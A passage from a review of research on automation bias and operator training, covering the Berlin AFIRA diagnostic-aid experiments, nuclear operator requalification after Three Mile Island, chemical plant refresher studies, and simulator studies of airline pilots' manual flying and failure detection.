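Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had tried the opposite training in 2006. As Bahner and colleagues describe it, AFIRA gave some students false diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. In the later test, the students who had experienced false diagnoses checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but they did not look at readings any more often when AFIRA gave no alarm. The finding about readings prompted the experiment with missed alarms, though it came from an exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

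A 2008 journal article by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also found that meeting automation failures in training increased checking. It is less clear whether it prevented commission errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in that experiment followed a false diagnosis, which is about five of the 24. If there were twelve in each group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five errors had come from the untrained group. The people who made the error had generally checked less, so better checking should reduce errors, but an experiment this small could hardly demonstrate it.

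The share of people who follow AFIRA's first false diagnosis ranges from about a fifth to three quarters across these experiments. How easily a person can expose a false diagnosis probably depends on the fault and the version of the simulation. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing groups within an experiment, but they do not show how often operators in general follow bad advice.

### People learn which function fails

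The results from the two kinds of training suggest that people learn which of the automation's functions fails and monitor that one, rather than learning only that the automation can fail. Bahner and colleagues regard this as desirable, because an operator ought to distrust the unreliable part of a system and trust the rest. They note that it conflicts with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust of one function spread to others.

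Researchers who study simple warning systems make a similar distinction between reliance, which is doing nothing while the warning light is off, and compliance, which is acting when it comes on. Missed alarms should mainly reduce reliance and false alarms mainly compliance, though researchers disagree about how independent the two are. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues likewise treat missing advice and incorrect advice as different problems when an operator encounters a first failure.

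This specificity partly answers Bainbridge's worry that planting faults would make operators distrust the whole system. The students in Berlin became more watchful of one function and kept using the other as before. For the same reason, a trainer who plants only missed alarms leaves operators unprepared for a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every automated function.

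That is manageable for AFIRA, which has two main functions, but a real control system may have dozens, and trainers then need a way to choose which failures to include. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, discuss a scheme by Skraaning and Jamieson that sorts automation errors by their visible symptoms, for use in designing training scenarios. They add their own classification, based on the distinction between practised skills, learned rules and reasoning from knowledge. Such schemes can help trainers cover the failures they already know about, but not the unforeseen ones that worried Bainbridge.

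People who meet several kinds of failure may become more careful about all of them, including kinds they have never met. The two training experiments do not show whether this happens, because neither had a group that met both missed alarms and false diagnoses. A useful follow-up would train people on two kinds of failure and test them on a third. If they did no better than people who had only received a warning, operators would need separate practice for each kind.

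### How long one bad experience lasts

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether the effect of a failure fades when the aid then works well. They expected good experience with the aid to build trust, so that people would check less. Checking less would save effort, and as long as nothing went wrong, that saving would encourage people to check even less. They expected a failure to have the opposite effect, and a stronger one.

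Eighty-eight engineering students worked with a version of AFIRA that carried out the repair itself once they confirmed its diagnosis. Half of them received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. AFIRA then diagnosed either five faults correctly over half an hour or twenty over two hours before giving a false diagnosis. The researchers had told everybody to expect five half-hour blocks, so nobody could guess when the session would end.

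Roughly as expected, trust in the aid, rated on a ten-point scale, dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered only after many correct diagnoses. Checking did not rise and fall with trust. Over the two hours, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. This gap did not appear to narrow as the aid gave more correct diagnoses. People can evidently regain trust in an aid and still keep checking it, which is another reason to be wary of using trust ratings to predict who will miss its failures.

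Students who had experienced an earlier failure also made fewer commission errors. Two of these 44 students followed the final false diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not experienced one. The researchers' test gives p < 0.03, while Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.05.

Most of the difference in these totals arose after five correct diagnoses, when six of the 22 students without an earlier failure made the error and none of the 22 with one did. After twenty correct diagnoses, three students without an earlier failure and two with one made it, so after two hours the groups differed by one person. With so few errors, the smaller difference could easily be chance, and it does not prove that the benefit had worn off. But the only evidence for a lasting effect comes from the clicks, not the errors.

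The clicks are also a limited measure, because both groups opened more than 90 per cent of the necessary readings and had little room to improve. Whether the last few per cent matter depends on what people do with the readings they open.

### Looking at a reading without taking it in

In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, about one in five of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Manzey and colleagues found the same behaviour in more people when they compared three versions of AFIRA. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second also recommended actions, and the third also carried them out. Forty-two students used one of these versions, and fourteen worked without AFIRA.

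When AFIRA first gave a false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it, including 11 who had opened all the necessary readings. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. Those who caught the false diagnosis spent longer on each reading when the readings did not fit, whereas those who followed AFIRA spent no longer than usual.

One explanation is that these students noticed the contradiction and decided to believe AFIRA anyway. The experiment with 88 students tested this by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis and asking what the readings had been. Of the eleven who followed the false diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary reading. The other five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. The nitrogen flow had been much lower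 than normal, but three reported a normal flow, which is what they should have seen if AFIRA had been right.

Only one of the eleven knew about the contradictory evidence and followed AFIRA anyway. Among the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something directly in front of them. Four people is a small sample, and they may also have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. But that explanation fits badly with the earlier group who spent no extra time on readings that should have puzzled them.

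An employer who judges training by using computer logs to check whether operators opened the right screens would give full marks to operators who learned nothing from those screens. Training that only adds another step to a checklist could produce this behaviour. It might work better to have trainees, before they open a reading, say what it should be if the diagnosis is right. This is only a suggestion, as the Berlin group did not try it.

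People also tended to skip the most laborious part of a check. For the most complex faults, students had to adjust the system and watch its response, as well as open readings, to tell two possible causes apart. Those whose AFIRA carried out repairs automatically ran this test less often than users of the two less powerful versions, though most of them still opened the readings. How well people check simple faults in training, where two clicks are enough, might therefore overstate how well they would check a difficult one.

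The same comparison provides some evidence about taking over, because after two hours with AFIRA all three groups had to find and manage faults by hand again. They identified faults faster than they had before using it. But students whose AFIRA had carried out the repairs were slightly worse than before at keeping oxygen within limits, while the other two groups had improved. Practising with false diagnoses would not correct this decline in manual control, which calls for practice in controlling the system.

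### What the 2010 verdicts cover

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded, as mentioned earlier, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These conclusions seem to conflict with Manzey's own experiments, but they are about different things, and the word "prevent" has to be read carefully.

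The conclusion about complacency concerns simple practice, which most naturally means more time on the same task, so it is not evidence against practice with failures. The Berlin results are consistent with this. Students who had practised by hand for four hours and then worked with a faultless aid for an hour mostly overlooked the first unannounced fault. Students who had trained for the same length of time with an aid that failed did much better.

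In the review, automation bias includes both omission and commission errors, so the second conclusion covers everything the Berlin group tested. The experiments mostly support its claim about instructions. The researchers explicitly warned all the students, and most of those who had only the warning still missed the first silent fault. The warning was plainly not enough, though it may have helped a little, since there was no unwarned group for comparison.

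The conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias is right only if "prevent" means eliminate. Experiencing misses beforehand cut omission errors at the first miss from 80% to 18%, and experiencing an early false diagnosis cut commission errors from 20% to under 5%, though some people still made the error in both cases. These results would contradict a claim that no training reduces automation bias, but Manzey does not seem to have believed that, since Manzey and colleagues recommend considering experience of automation failures when designing training. The experiments support the narrower claim that people trained on one kind of failure remain about as vulnerable to another.

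### After a week and after eight months

The students in these experiments experienced the practice failures within hours of the test. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real work such effects develop over months and years, and that it is hard to know how the shorter timescale affected the results. The same-day results are of little use for an operator who trains in January and faces a failure in October unless the effect lasts that long.

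A later experiment on simulated process control left a week between training and test. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. In a three-hour test, all of them faced both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Errors were also much more common when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. This agrees with the Berlin finding that practice with missed alarms does not protect people against bad advice, and extends it to a test one week after training. Training on misses might even make matters worse by teaching people that the aid is right whenever it gives a diagnosis. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test.

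The only evidence for longer gaps concerns a different ability. In *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people on CAMS, the simulation from which AutoCAMS developed, and tested them for an hour. They retested 17 of them eight months later, with no practice in between. Performance did not show the general decline the researchers expected, but with complex faults people concentrated more on the main task at the expense of the others.

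Eight of the original 25 participants did not take the second test, and if the weaker ones were more likely to drop out, the result looks better than it should. It is still encouraging for skill at managing faults, because the participants had no job that would have refreshed their knowledge. But they had no diagnostic aid to check. Someone might remember for eight months how to tell a leak from a blocked valve, yet stop looking for leaks within a week of working with a reliable alarm.

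Sauer and colleagues also taught some participants fixed procedures for dealing with faults and others how the parts of the system affect one another. The researchers expected procedures to help with familiar faults and an understanding of the system to help with new ones. The two groups managed the system differently and formed different mental pictures of it, but controlled it about equally well. Their similar control performance gives little support to Bainbridge's preference for teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses. The comparison did not test whether people who understand a system are quicker to doubt an aid that misdiagnoses its faults.

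## Refresher training in nuclear and chemical control rooms

US nuclear operators train throughout their careers for faults that most of them will never meet. They take a simulator test every year and a written examination every two years, and must pass both to renew their licences. If refresher training keeps people able to catch rare failures for years rather than hours, the effect should be visible in this industry. There is plenty of evidence on how crews respond to alarms, but much less on whether they notice a fault that raises no alarm.

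### From Three Mile Island to a simulator for each plant

The present system grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened as designed to let off pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They also saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure in the reactor's cooling system, and concluded that the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

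The crew knew at once that something was wrong, because more than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. But they did not detect the open valve, and they misdiagnosed what they did see.

*The Need for Change*, the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, called the operators' training greatly deficient. They had practised on the reactor manufacturer's simulator, which could not show the water level in the pressuriser rising while the pressure fell, as happened in the accident. The same fault, a relief valve stuck open, had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. The operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crews at Three Mile Island. Their training left out a fault that had already happened, whereas Bainbridge worried about faults that no trainer can imagine.

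In 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set simulator requirements, and the resulting rule took effect in May 1987. The rule added simulator training and operating tests on simulators to the refresher programme, which the industry calls requalification (Federal Register, 1994). Programmes usually use a plant-referenced simulator, which eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* defines as one that models the systems operators deal with in the control room of a specific plant, includes its consoles and lets them use its procedures. Section 55.46 requires the simulator to respond as the plant would be expected to, and requires its owner to keep testing it and correcting discrepancies.

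Simulators have since replaced some practice on real reactors as well. Applicants for a licence must make at least five significant control manipulations that change the reactor's power or reactivity, and NRC's *Operator License Eligibility and Use of Simulation Facilities in Operator Licensing* (2001) allowed them to do this on a simulator of the plant. NRC (1999) staff had reported that plant owners valued simulators because they were cheaper, allowed a wider range of manipulations and gave more time for individual teaching. These are good reasons to use a simulator to teach people to operate the controls, but they have little to do with noticing a fault during a quiet night shift.

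### The two-year cycle

Section 55.59, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires each operator to complete a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months and to pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. The operating test combines a walk through the plant with work on the simulator. According to eCFR, operators must pass these examinations to renew their licences. Many plants train crews far more often than once a year, typically taking each crew off shift for a week of training every five or six weeks.

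The section also lists more than two dozen operations and faults to practise. Operators must practise some of them every year, including loss of cooling water and loss of electrical power, and the others every two years. The two-year items include a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity and a failure of the instruments that measure the nuclear reaction. So the rules provide for practice with failing automation, though possibly only once every two years.

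Plants can depart from the list if the NRC approves a programme based on what it calls a systems approach to training. Trainers then analyse the job, derive learning objectives from it, teach and test against those objectives, and revise the course according to how trained staff perform at work. The last step is hard for rare faults. If no one at the plant has dealt with a stuck valve in twenty years, trainers can't use performance at work to judge whether the lesson on stuck valves was effective.

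Operators must score at least 80% to pass the written examination. On the simulator, the crew works through a scenario together, and examiners check whether it completes the critical tasks, which are those that protect the reactor or the public. They also rate how well the crew diagnoses events from alarms and readings, follows procedures, operates the controls and communicates. An operator who overlooks a gauge may pass because a colleague notices it. This is a fair test of safety, since crews also work together on shift, but a poor measure of what one person would detect alone.

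NRC inspectors also aim to watch control room work and requalification sessions every quarter, although NRC guidance lets them defer a visit when a plant has no suitable activity. To keep an active licence, operators must stand a minimum number of shifts each quarter. These shifts keep them familiar with the plant in its normal state but seldom give them practice with failures.

The rules are being revised. Part 53, the new framework for advanced reactors, keeps the 24-month limit for continuing training (eCFR). *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) reports that the NRC has tied the grading of mistakes in operating tests more closely to their safety significance. This is sensible for deciding who may run a reactor, but a crew could lose few marks for missing a faulty reading that does no harm in the scenario, even though the same lapse might matter in other conditions. *Nuclear Reactor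 Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a broader proposal from September, and lists more flexibility in licensing control room staff among the proposal's aims, but no change to the refresher cycle.

### How fast unused skills fade

Whether two years is too long depends on how quickly people lose a skill they do not use. The standard reference, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), is a meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 articles. It expresses the loss as a standardised difference, the change in average performance divided by the spread between people. The difference was practically zero (−0.01) immediately after training and −1.4 after more than a year without practice.

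If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person after a loss of 1.4 standard deviations scores below about 92% of the people who had just finished training. It does not mean that people forget 92% of what they learned. How much this loss matters depends on the task. If nearly everyone starts far above the level the job needs, the average person may still be competent a year later.

People also lost less skill on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, and less on tasks scored for speed than on tasks scored for accuracy. Diagnosing a fault from a set of readings is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters, so that skill probably fades faster. The skill of turning a valve smoothly by hand should last longer. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Bainbridge's emphasis on the decay of manual skill, because she was writing about timing and the feel for how a process responds, which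 have a large cognitive part.

These figures come from people who did not use the skill at all during the interval. A nuclear operator, by contrast, may train on loss of cooling water and return to the simulator five weeks later for a loss of electrical power. Much of the second session refreshes what the first one taught, such as finding the right procedure, reading the panels and reporting to the supervisor. Only the skills specific to one fault go unpractised for up to two years. If a fault has an early sign that appears in no other scenario, operators have to remember that sign for the whole interval.

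Emergency procedures can ease some of that burden. After Three Mile Island, the industry rewrote them so that crews could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the cause. A crew that has forgotten how a particular leak develops can still keep the core covered with water. But operators start an emergency procedure in response to an alarm or an automatic shutdown, so the new procedures helped much more with diagnosis and response than with detection.

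### Refreshers for a chemical plant

US law requires much less of chemical plants than of nuclear plants. The federal standard for processes that use highly hazardous chemicals requires refresher training at least every three years but does not prescribe a simulator test. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed fifteen people after operators overfilled a distillation tower during start-up. The level instrument showed the liquid falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and recommended that BP use simulators or similar tools to train operators to recognise and handle abnormal situations.

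Start-ups are rare in plants that run continuously for months or years, so operators can forget how to do them. In *Counteracting Skill Decay* (2014), Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank compared four refreshers meant to prevent this, using a simulated plant that separates waste water into its components. Each participant practised the start-up again, demonstrated it as a test, answered questions about the procedure, or rehearsed the steps mentally. Participants had their refresher about a week after learning the task and took a final test about a week after that.

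Carrying out the start-up again, whether as practice or as a test, had the clearest benefit. This suggests that an annual operating test for nuclear operators may itself refresh the skill it measures. Mental rehearsal would be useful to employers who cannot afford a simulator, but it can refresh only what a person still remembers. Someone who has forgotten a step, or remembers it in the wrong order, will rehearse the mistake.

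The experiment is weak evidence about detecting failures. Participants knew they were about to start the plant and had to recall a sequence they had been taught, but they did not have to notice a wrong gauge reading while doing other work. At Texas City, the operators needed to suspect the level reading, for example by working out that liquid had been flowing into the tower for hours while almost none was leaving. An operator could remember every step of a start-up without working this out. The experiment's interval of about two weeks is also short compared with the legal maximum of three years between refreshers.

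### When the instruments mislead

Simulator tests include failures of automation. In a typical test, a pressure sensor fails and the automatic controller acts on the false reading, opening or closing valves it should have left alone. An alarm soon sounds, and the operator compares the sensor with its neighbours, switches the controller to manual and stabilises the plant. This exercise covers diagnosis and takeover well, but the alarm makes detection easy.

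Slow sensor drift that stays within alarm limits is harder to detect, and it is also awkward to examine. The drift might take days to matter, while a test scenario lasts about an hour, and there is no clear moment when the crew should have acted. For these reasons alone, exam writers will tend to choose events with alarms, even if they are well aware of silent failures.

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) describes the best test of the difference. Researchers used a large simulator at Halden in Norway to collect data for checking methods of predicting human error. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with a ruptured steam generator tube, which lets radioactive water leak from the reactor's cooling system into the steam system. In the simpler version, radiation readings pointed to the leak. In the complex version, a steam line broke first and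 those readings were missing.

Later in the complex version, the crews used a relief valve to lower the pressure and then tried to close it, but it stayed partly open. The control room showed the valve as open for seven crews and as closed for the other seven. The light at Three Mile Island had also appeared to show a closed valve.

| Task | What the instruments showed | Crews that missed the time limit |
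|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | Radiation readings available | 1 of 14 |
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | Radiation readings missing, after a steam line break | 7 of 14 |
| Isolate the leaking relief valve | Valve shown as open | 0 of 7 |
| Isolate the leaking relief valve | Valve shown as closed | 7 of 7 |

The relief valve result is as clear as such a small sample allows. If the indicator made no difference, a seven-to-nothing split in either direction would occur by chance about once in 1,700 experiments. The scores count crews that acted too late, so those crews might still have found the leak with more time. They had only five minutes to respond to the relief valve, were already handling an emergency, and were using computer screens that differed from the panels in their own control rooms. Even so, the crews were licensed and had regular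 simulator training, and the industry had learned thirty years earlier about a relief valve that was open when its light suggested it was closed.

The steam generator result is harder to interpret because the broken steam line gave the crews extra work as well as making the situation confusing. The extra work, rather than the missing readings, may have caused some of the delay.

Training may still have helped the crews in both comparisons, since without it they might have been slow even when the indicator was right. But the relief valve result shows that competence with a correct indicator did not carry over to a false one, at least within five minutes. Practice with missed alarms had similarly specific effects in the Berlin experiments.

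Halden's scenarios were emergencies, in which the crew already knew that the plant was in trouble. For *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) watched operators at work to study a different problem, silent failures during normal operation. They found that the main difficulty was picking out meaningful changes from a lot of noise, including meaningless alarms and readings affected by maintenance. Operators coped by devising their own aids, such as adjusting an alarm to remind them to check something. A simulator session that starts with a tidy control room and moves quickly to a serious fault gives them little practice at picking out meaningful changes from noise.

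Larger datasets may eventually help show whether training restores detection. The NRC's SACADA database contains results from plants' own simulator training, with separate records of whether crews had trouble detecting, diagnosing, deciding or operating the controls. It also records whether there was an alarm to detect. In South Korea, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute collects comparable records under a scheme called HuREX. Both were built mainly to estimate how often crews make errors, for use in risk calculations. To show whether training restores detection, the records would also have to include how long ago each crew last practised the fault.

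### What the safety record can show

No US power reactor has had a core meltdown since 1979, but that record alone is very weak evidence about the effect of training. Roughly a hundred reactors have run for 47 years, which adds up to about 4,500 reactor-years without a meltdown. Suppose the true rate with poorly trained crews were one in 20,000 reactor-years, and good training cut it to one in 200,000. Even the poorly trained crews would have had about an 80% chance of getting through the whole period without a meltdown, so the record would not reveal a tenfold benefit from training.

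Training was also only one of many changes made after Three Mile Island. The NRC required plants to show the actual position of relief valves rather than the signal sent to them. Companies redesigned displays, rewrote procedures, put an engineer on shift to advise the crew and set up an organisation to share incident reports. These changes make it hard to tell how much training contributed. For example, if a plant has replaced a misleading valve light with an accurate one, its crews will do better on that fault whether or not anyone has trained them to distrust the light.

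Nobody can compare trained operators with untrained ones, because the law requires every licensed operator to train. Trainers could instead compare crews that last practised a fault at different times, without withholding required training. Crews already come to the simulator every few weeks. Trainers could randomly assign some crews to practise a silent fault two months before a test and others two years before, then present that fault at the start of a simulator week, before any teaching. If detection fell as the gap grew, trainers would learn how often to repeat the exercise.

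Simulator examinations test operators on rare emergencies, which is a better argument for them than the safety record. A plant may run for decades without a serious leak, so performance on shift can never show whether its crews could handle one. The annual test at least takes every operator through simulations of such events and records how they respond. It can reveal that a crew misreads a falling pressure before the mistake hurts anyone. Few other occupations test their staff on rare emergencies so regularly.

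That argument is sound for diagnosis and for operating the controls, but the simulator is a weaker test of detection. Operators in the simulator know that something will go wrong within the hour, while on an ordinary shift they have good reason to expect no failure. Nearly every session also contains a fault, so examiners have few false alarms to count. Including some sessions without faults would correct this second problem and make the simulator slightly more like the job.

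## Airline pilots who practise flying by hand

Control room operators can seldom run a plant by hand just to keep in practice, but airline pilots can switch off much of their automation on an ordinary flight. Regulators in the United States and Europe encourage them to do so. But most research on this practice measures how accurately pilots steer, and very little measures whether they notice failures.

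Pilots can switch off automation in steps. The autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. With both off, pilots can still follow the flight director, which shows them on the display where to steer. If they switch that off too, they fly on "raw data", reading the basic instruments and working out the corrections themselves. A separate flight management computer tracks the planned route and sends turn commands to the autopilot or flight director. So a pilot who follows the flight director by hand practises moving the controls but gets little practice in deciding where the aircraft should go.

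### Three false instruments and no warning

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested both steering and the response to failures. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines each spent about five hours in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, including 623 in the previous year, so they were flying regularly. The copilot worked for the researchers and carried out tasks on request but, unlike a real colleague, did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

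The researchers created three instrument failures. In one, the pilot's altimeter lagged, and in another, the pilot's heading indicator pointed the wrong way, while the cockpit's other altimeters and heading indicators still worked. In the third, they blocked the system that senses air pressure, which made every airspeed indicator wrong in the same way. They had secretly disabled the usual warnings for such failures, so all three were automation misses.

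| What the pilots did | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or neared a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |

The 94% figure means that one of the sixteen pilots said nothing about one of the three failures. All sixteen said something about the other two. The table shows that pilots nearly always noticed something was wrong, but often failed to check it, work out the cause or keep the aircraft where it should be. The abstract could suggest that they overlooked the faults, because it lists recognising instrument failures among the tasks that gave pilots more frequent and significant problems.

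Seven of the eleven pilots who checked another altimeter still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did all five who didn't check. Thirteen of the sixteen pilots diagnosed the altimeter fault and twelve strayed, so at least nine did both. These pilots presumably diagnosed the fault too late, or kept following the false reading while they thought about it.

The airspeed failure was worse, because no airspeed indicator in the cockpit was right. Fifteen pilots diagnosed it, but recognising the false airspeed evidently did not ensure that they could fly safely without it. Fifteen pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column as a warning. Half of the pilots had no more than two of these warnings, and the other half had between four and thirteen. At the first warning, fourteen pilots lowered the nose, as they should,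 but only five added thrust.

The near-perfect detection needs some qualification. Casner and colleagues do not report how long pilots took to notice each failure. The pilots who strayed from their altitude also set off an altitude alert, and nearly all of them set off the stall warning, so some may have spoken up only because an alarm sounded. The pilots also knew they were in an experiment and probably expected trouble.

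Many of the pilots were apparently steering by hand when the altimeter failed, since they followed the false reading instead of the flight director. A pilot watching an autopilot might have taken longer to notice the failure, as some did with icing in the Delft experiment. The results show that experienced pilots can recognise a misleading instrument in a simulator, but they are much weaker evidence of how soon the same pilots would notice one on a quiet night flight over the ocean.

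### Practice with puzzling readings

Seven of the sixteen pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included recognising and dealing with puzzling instrument readings. These seven did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, as Casner, Geven and Williams had also suggested in 2013.

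This is weak evidence against simulator practice. "At least sometimes" could mean last month or once in several years, and pilots may not remember accurately what a session contained. Practice also could not have improved detection much, because almost everyone noticed every failure.

Nine of the sixteen pilots diagnosed the heading fault, which left more room for improvement. But with groups of seven and nine, Fisher's exact test would have shown a significant benefit only if the nine had been all seven pilots with practice and two of the others, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The result does count against the idea that any exposure to strange readings in recurrent training makes pilots good at resolving them.

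### Steering lasts longer than navigation

The same pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. Eleven of them said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to maintain their skills, but only two ever switched off both. During the arrival, they missed 4 of 48 speed targets with full automation, 11 when they followed the flight director by hand and 7 when they flew by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. On the final approach, no pilot strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in either manual condition.

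The pilots had more trouble during the missed approach, when a pilot gives up the landing and climbs away. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one manual condition and 2 of 32 in the other, although the article's table and text differ on which condition was worse. Pilots who reported recent manual practice did not perform significantly better in any phase.

Navigation went much worse. For part of the session, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, a skill none of them practised on ordinary flights. All except one could tune in a beacon, but only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude from the chart and said it aloud, but then failed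 to begin descending to it.

Navigation errors like these are relevant to detecting failures, even though no equipment had failed. Pilots who no longer keep track of where the aircraft should be and what comes next have little to compare the automation's behaviour with. They may notice that two altimeters disagree but miss that the flight management computer is accurately following the wrong route.

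Casner and colleagues compare their findings with an experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, published in 1971, which trained pilots to fly on instruments until they were proficient and tested them again after four months without flying. Pilots who had learned to scan the instruments and handle the controls well forgot surprisingly little of these skills. But their ability to recall procedures, keep track of completed steps, picture the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. This agrees with the meta-analysis of skill decay mentioned earlier.

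The two experiments measure different kinds of forgetting. The pilots in the 1971 experiment stopped flying altogether, whereas modern pilots still fly but watch a computer navigate. Casner and colleagues reasoned that pilots may keep their navigation skills without ever switching the computer off if they follow it closely, for example by checking its route against the chart.

Mengelkoch and his co-authors measured the decline directly by testing the same people before and after the break, whereas Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group from older aircraft. Casner's pilots had all trained considerably in radio navigation early in their careers, and some loss of skill since then would naturally explain so many errors. But the experiment cannot show how large the loss was, or whether a regular hour of raw-data flying would have prevented it.

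### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, such as planning ahead, or something unrelated to the flight. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time with full automation, 11.7% when they steered by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% when they steered by hand on raw data.

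These figures support the explanation that operators of automated systems miss failures because their attention wanders. But they may exaggerate the benefit of hand-flying, because the pilots used full automation only during the arrival and flew the approach and missed approach by hand. People have less time to daydream in those busier phases anyway.

In a 2014 companion study based on the same simulator sessions, Casner and Schooler examined whether pilots use the time automation saves them to think ahead, as designers had hoped. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they found pilots' minds sometimes wandered instead when the flight was uneventful.

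Pilots who had a larger share of unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and had many more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (r = 0.76). That share did not correlate significantly with how well they held course, speed and altitude. Casner and colleagues interpret this to mean that pilots who habitually stop following the flight when the automation is on lose the skills they need when it is off.

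The correlations don't establish this, though it may be right. A pilot who was tired that day might daydream more and also handle a failure badly. Some pilots may be less conscientious and would have made more errors even if they had spent their careers in older aircraft. The estimates are also rough because the sample was only sixteen people. The 95% confidence interval for the navigation correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, and a few pilots with ten or more stall warnings could have strongly influenced the other correlation. The researchers did not ask what pilots were thinking about during the failures, so the higher correlation links daydreaming over the whole session with trouble in a single event.

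Even if hand-flying keeps a pilot's mind on the flight, the benefit could end when the autopilot goes back on. In the laboratory, Parasuraman and his colleagues found that ten minutes of manual control improved monitoring for the next 40 minutes. Casner and colleagues did not look for such an after-effect. If a pilot flies only the first and last few minutes of a nine-hour flight by hand, the effect would have to last for hours to cover the time on autopilot.

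### Recent practice and accurate flying

Studies of steering show more clearly that recent practice matters. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots from an airline that flew Boeing 737s. He published the main results with three colleagues in 2010. The pilots, who had just passed their regular licence check, had to fly an approach on raw data with one engine shut down and a crosswind, then abandon the landing because they could not see the runway. Examiners judged that 78% flew manually to the standard the airline wanted and that the manual flying of the other 22% was tolerable but weak.

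After allowing for total flying hours, pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month kept a steadier airspeed on the approach (r = −0.44 between number of manual approaches and variation in airspeed). Total flying hours had no significant correlation with any measure of performance. The pilots had flown three approaches by hand that month on average, and some had flown none.

Recent practice was correlated with how steadily pilots held their speed, and accounted for about a fifth of the variation between them. It was significantly related to twelve of the roughly seventy performance measures Ebbatson tested, more than the few expected by chance. Most of the twelve concerned how pilots moved the controls. Recent practice did not significantly predict how closely they kept to the correct path on the approach.

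These pilots may have practised more because they were already good at flying by hand, since pilots partly choose when to do it. Ebbatson acknowledges that pilots' attitudes to hand-flying may have affected how much recent practice they had. An airline could test whether practice itself improves their flying by randomly choosing which pilots fly extra manual approaches for a few months.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, avoided some of this self-selection by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them very different amounts of practice. Their 126 pilots, chosen at random from one European airline, flew either the short-haul Airbus A320 or the long-haul A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, a further analysis of the same flights, give these averages for the four groups:

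| Group | Number of pilots | Age | Total flying hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

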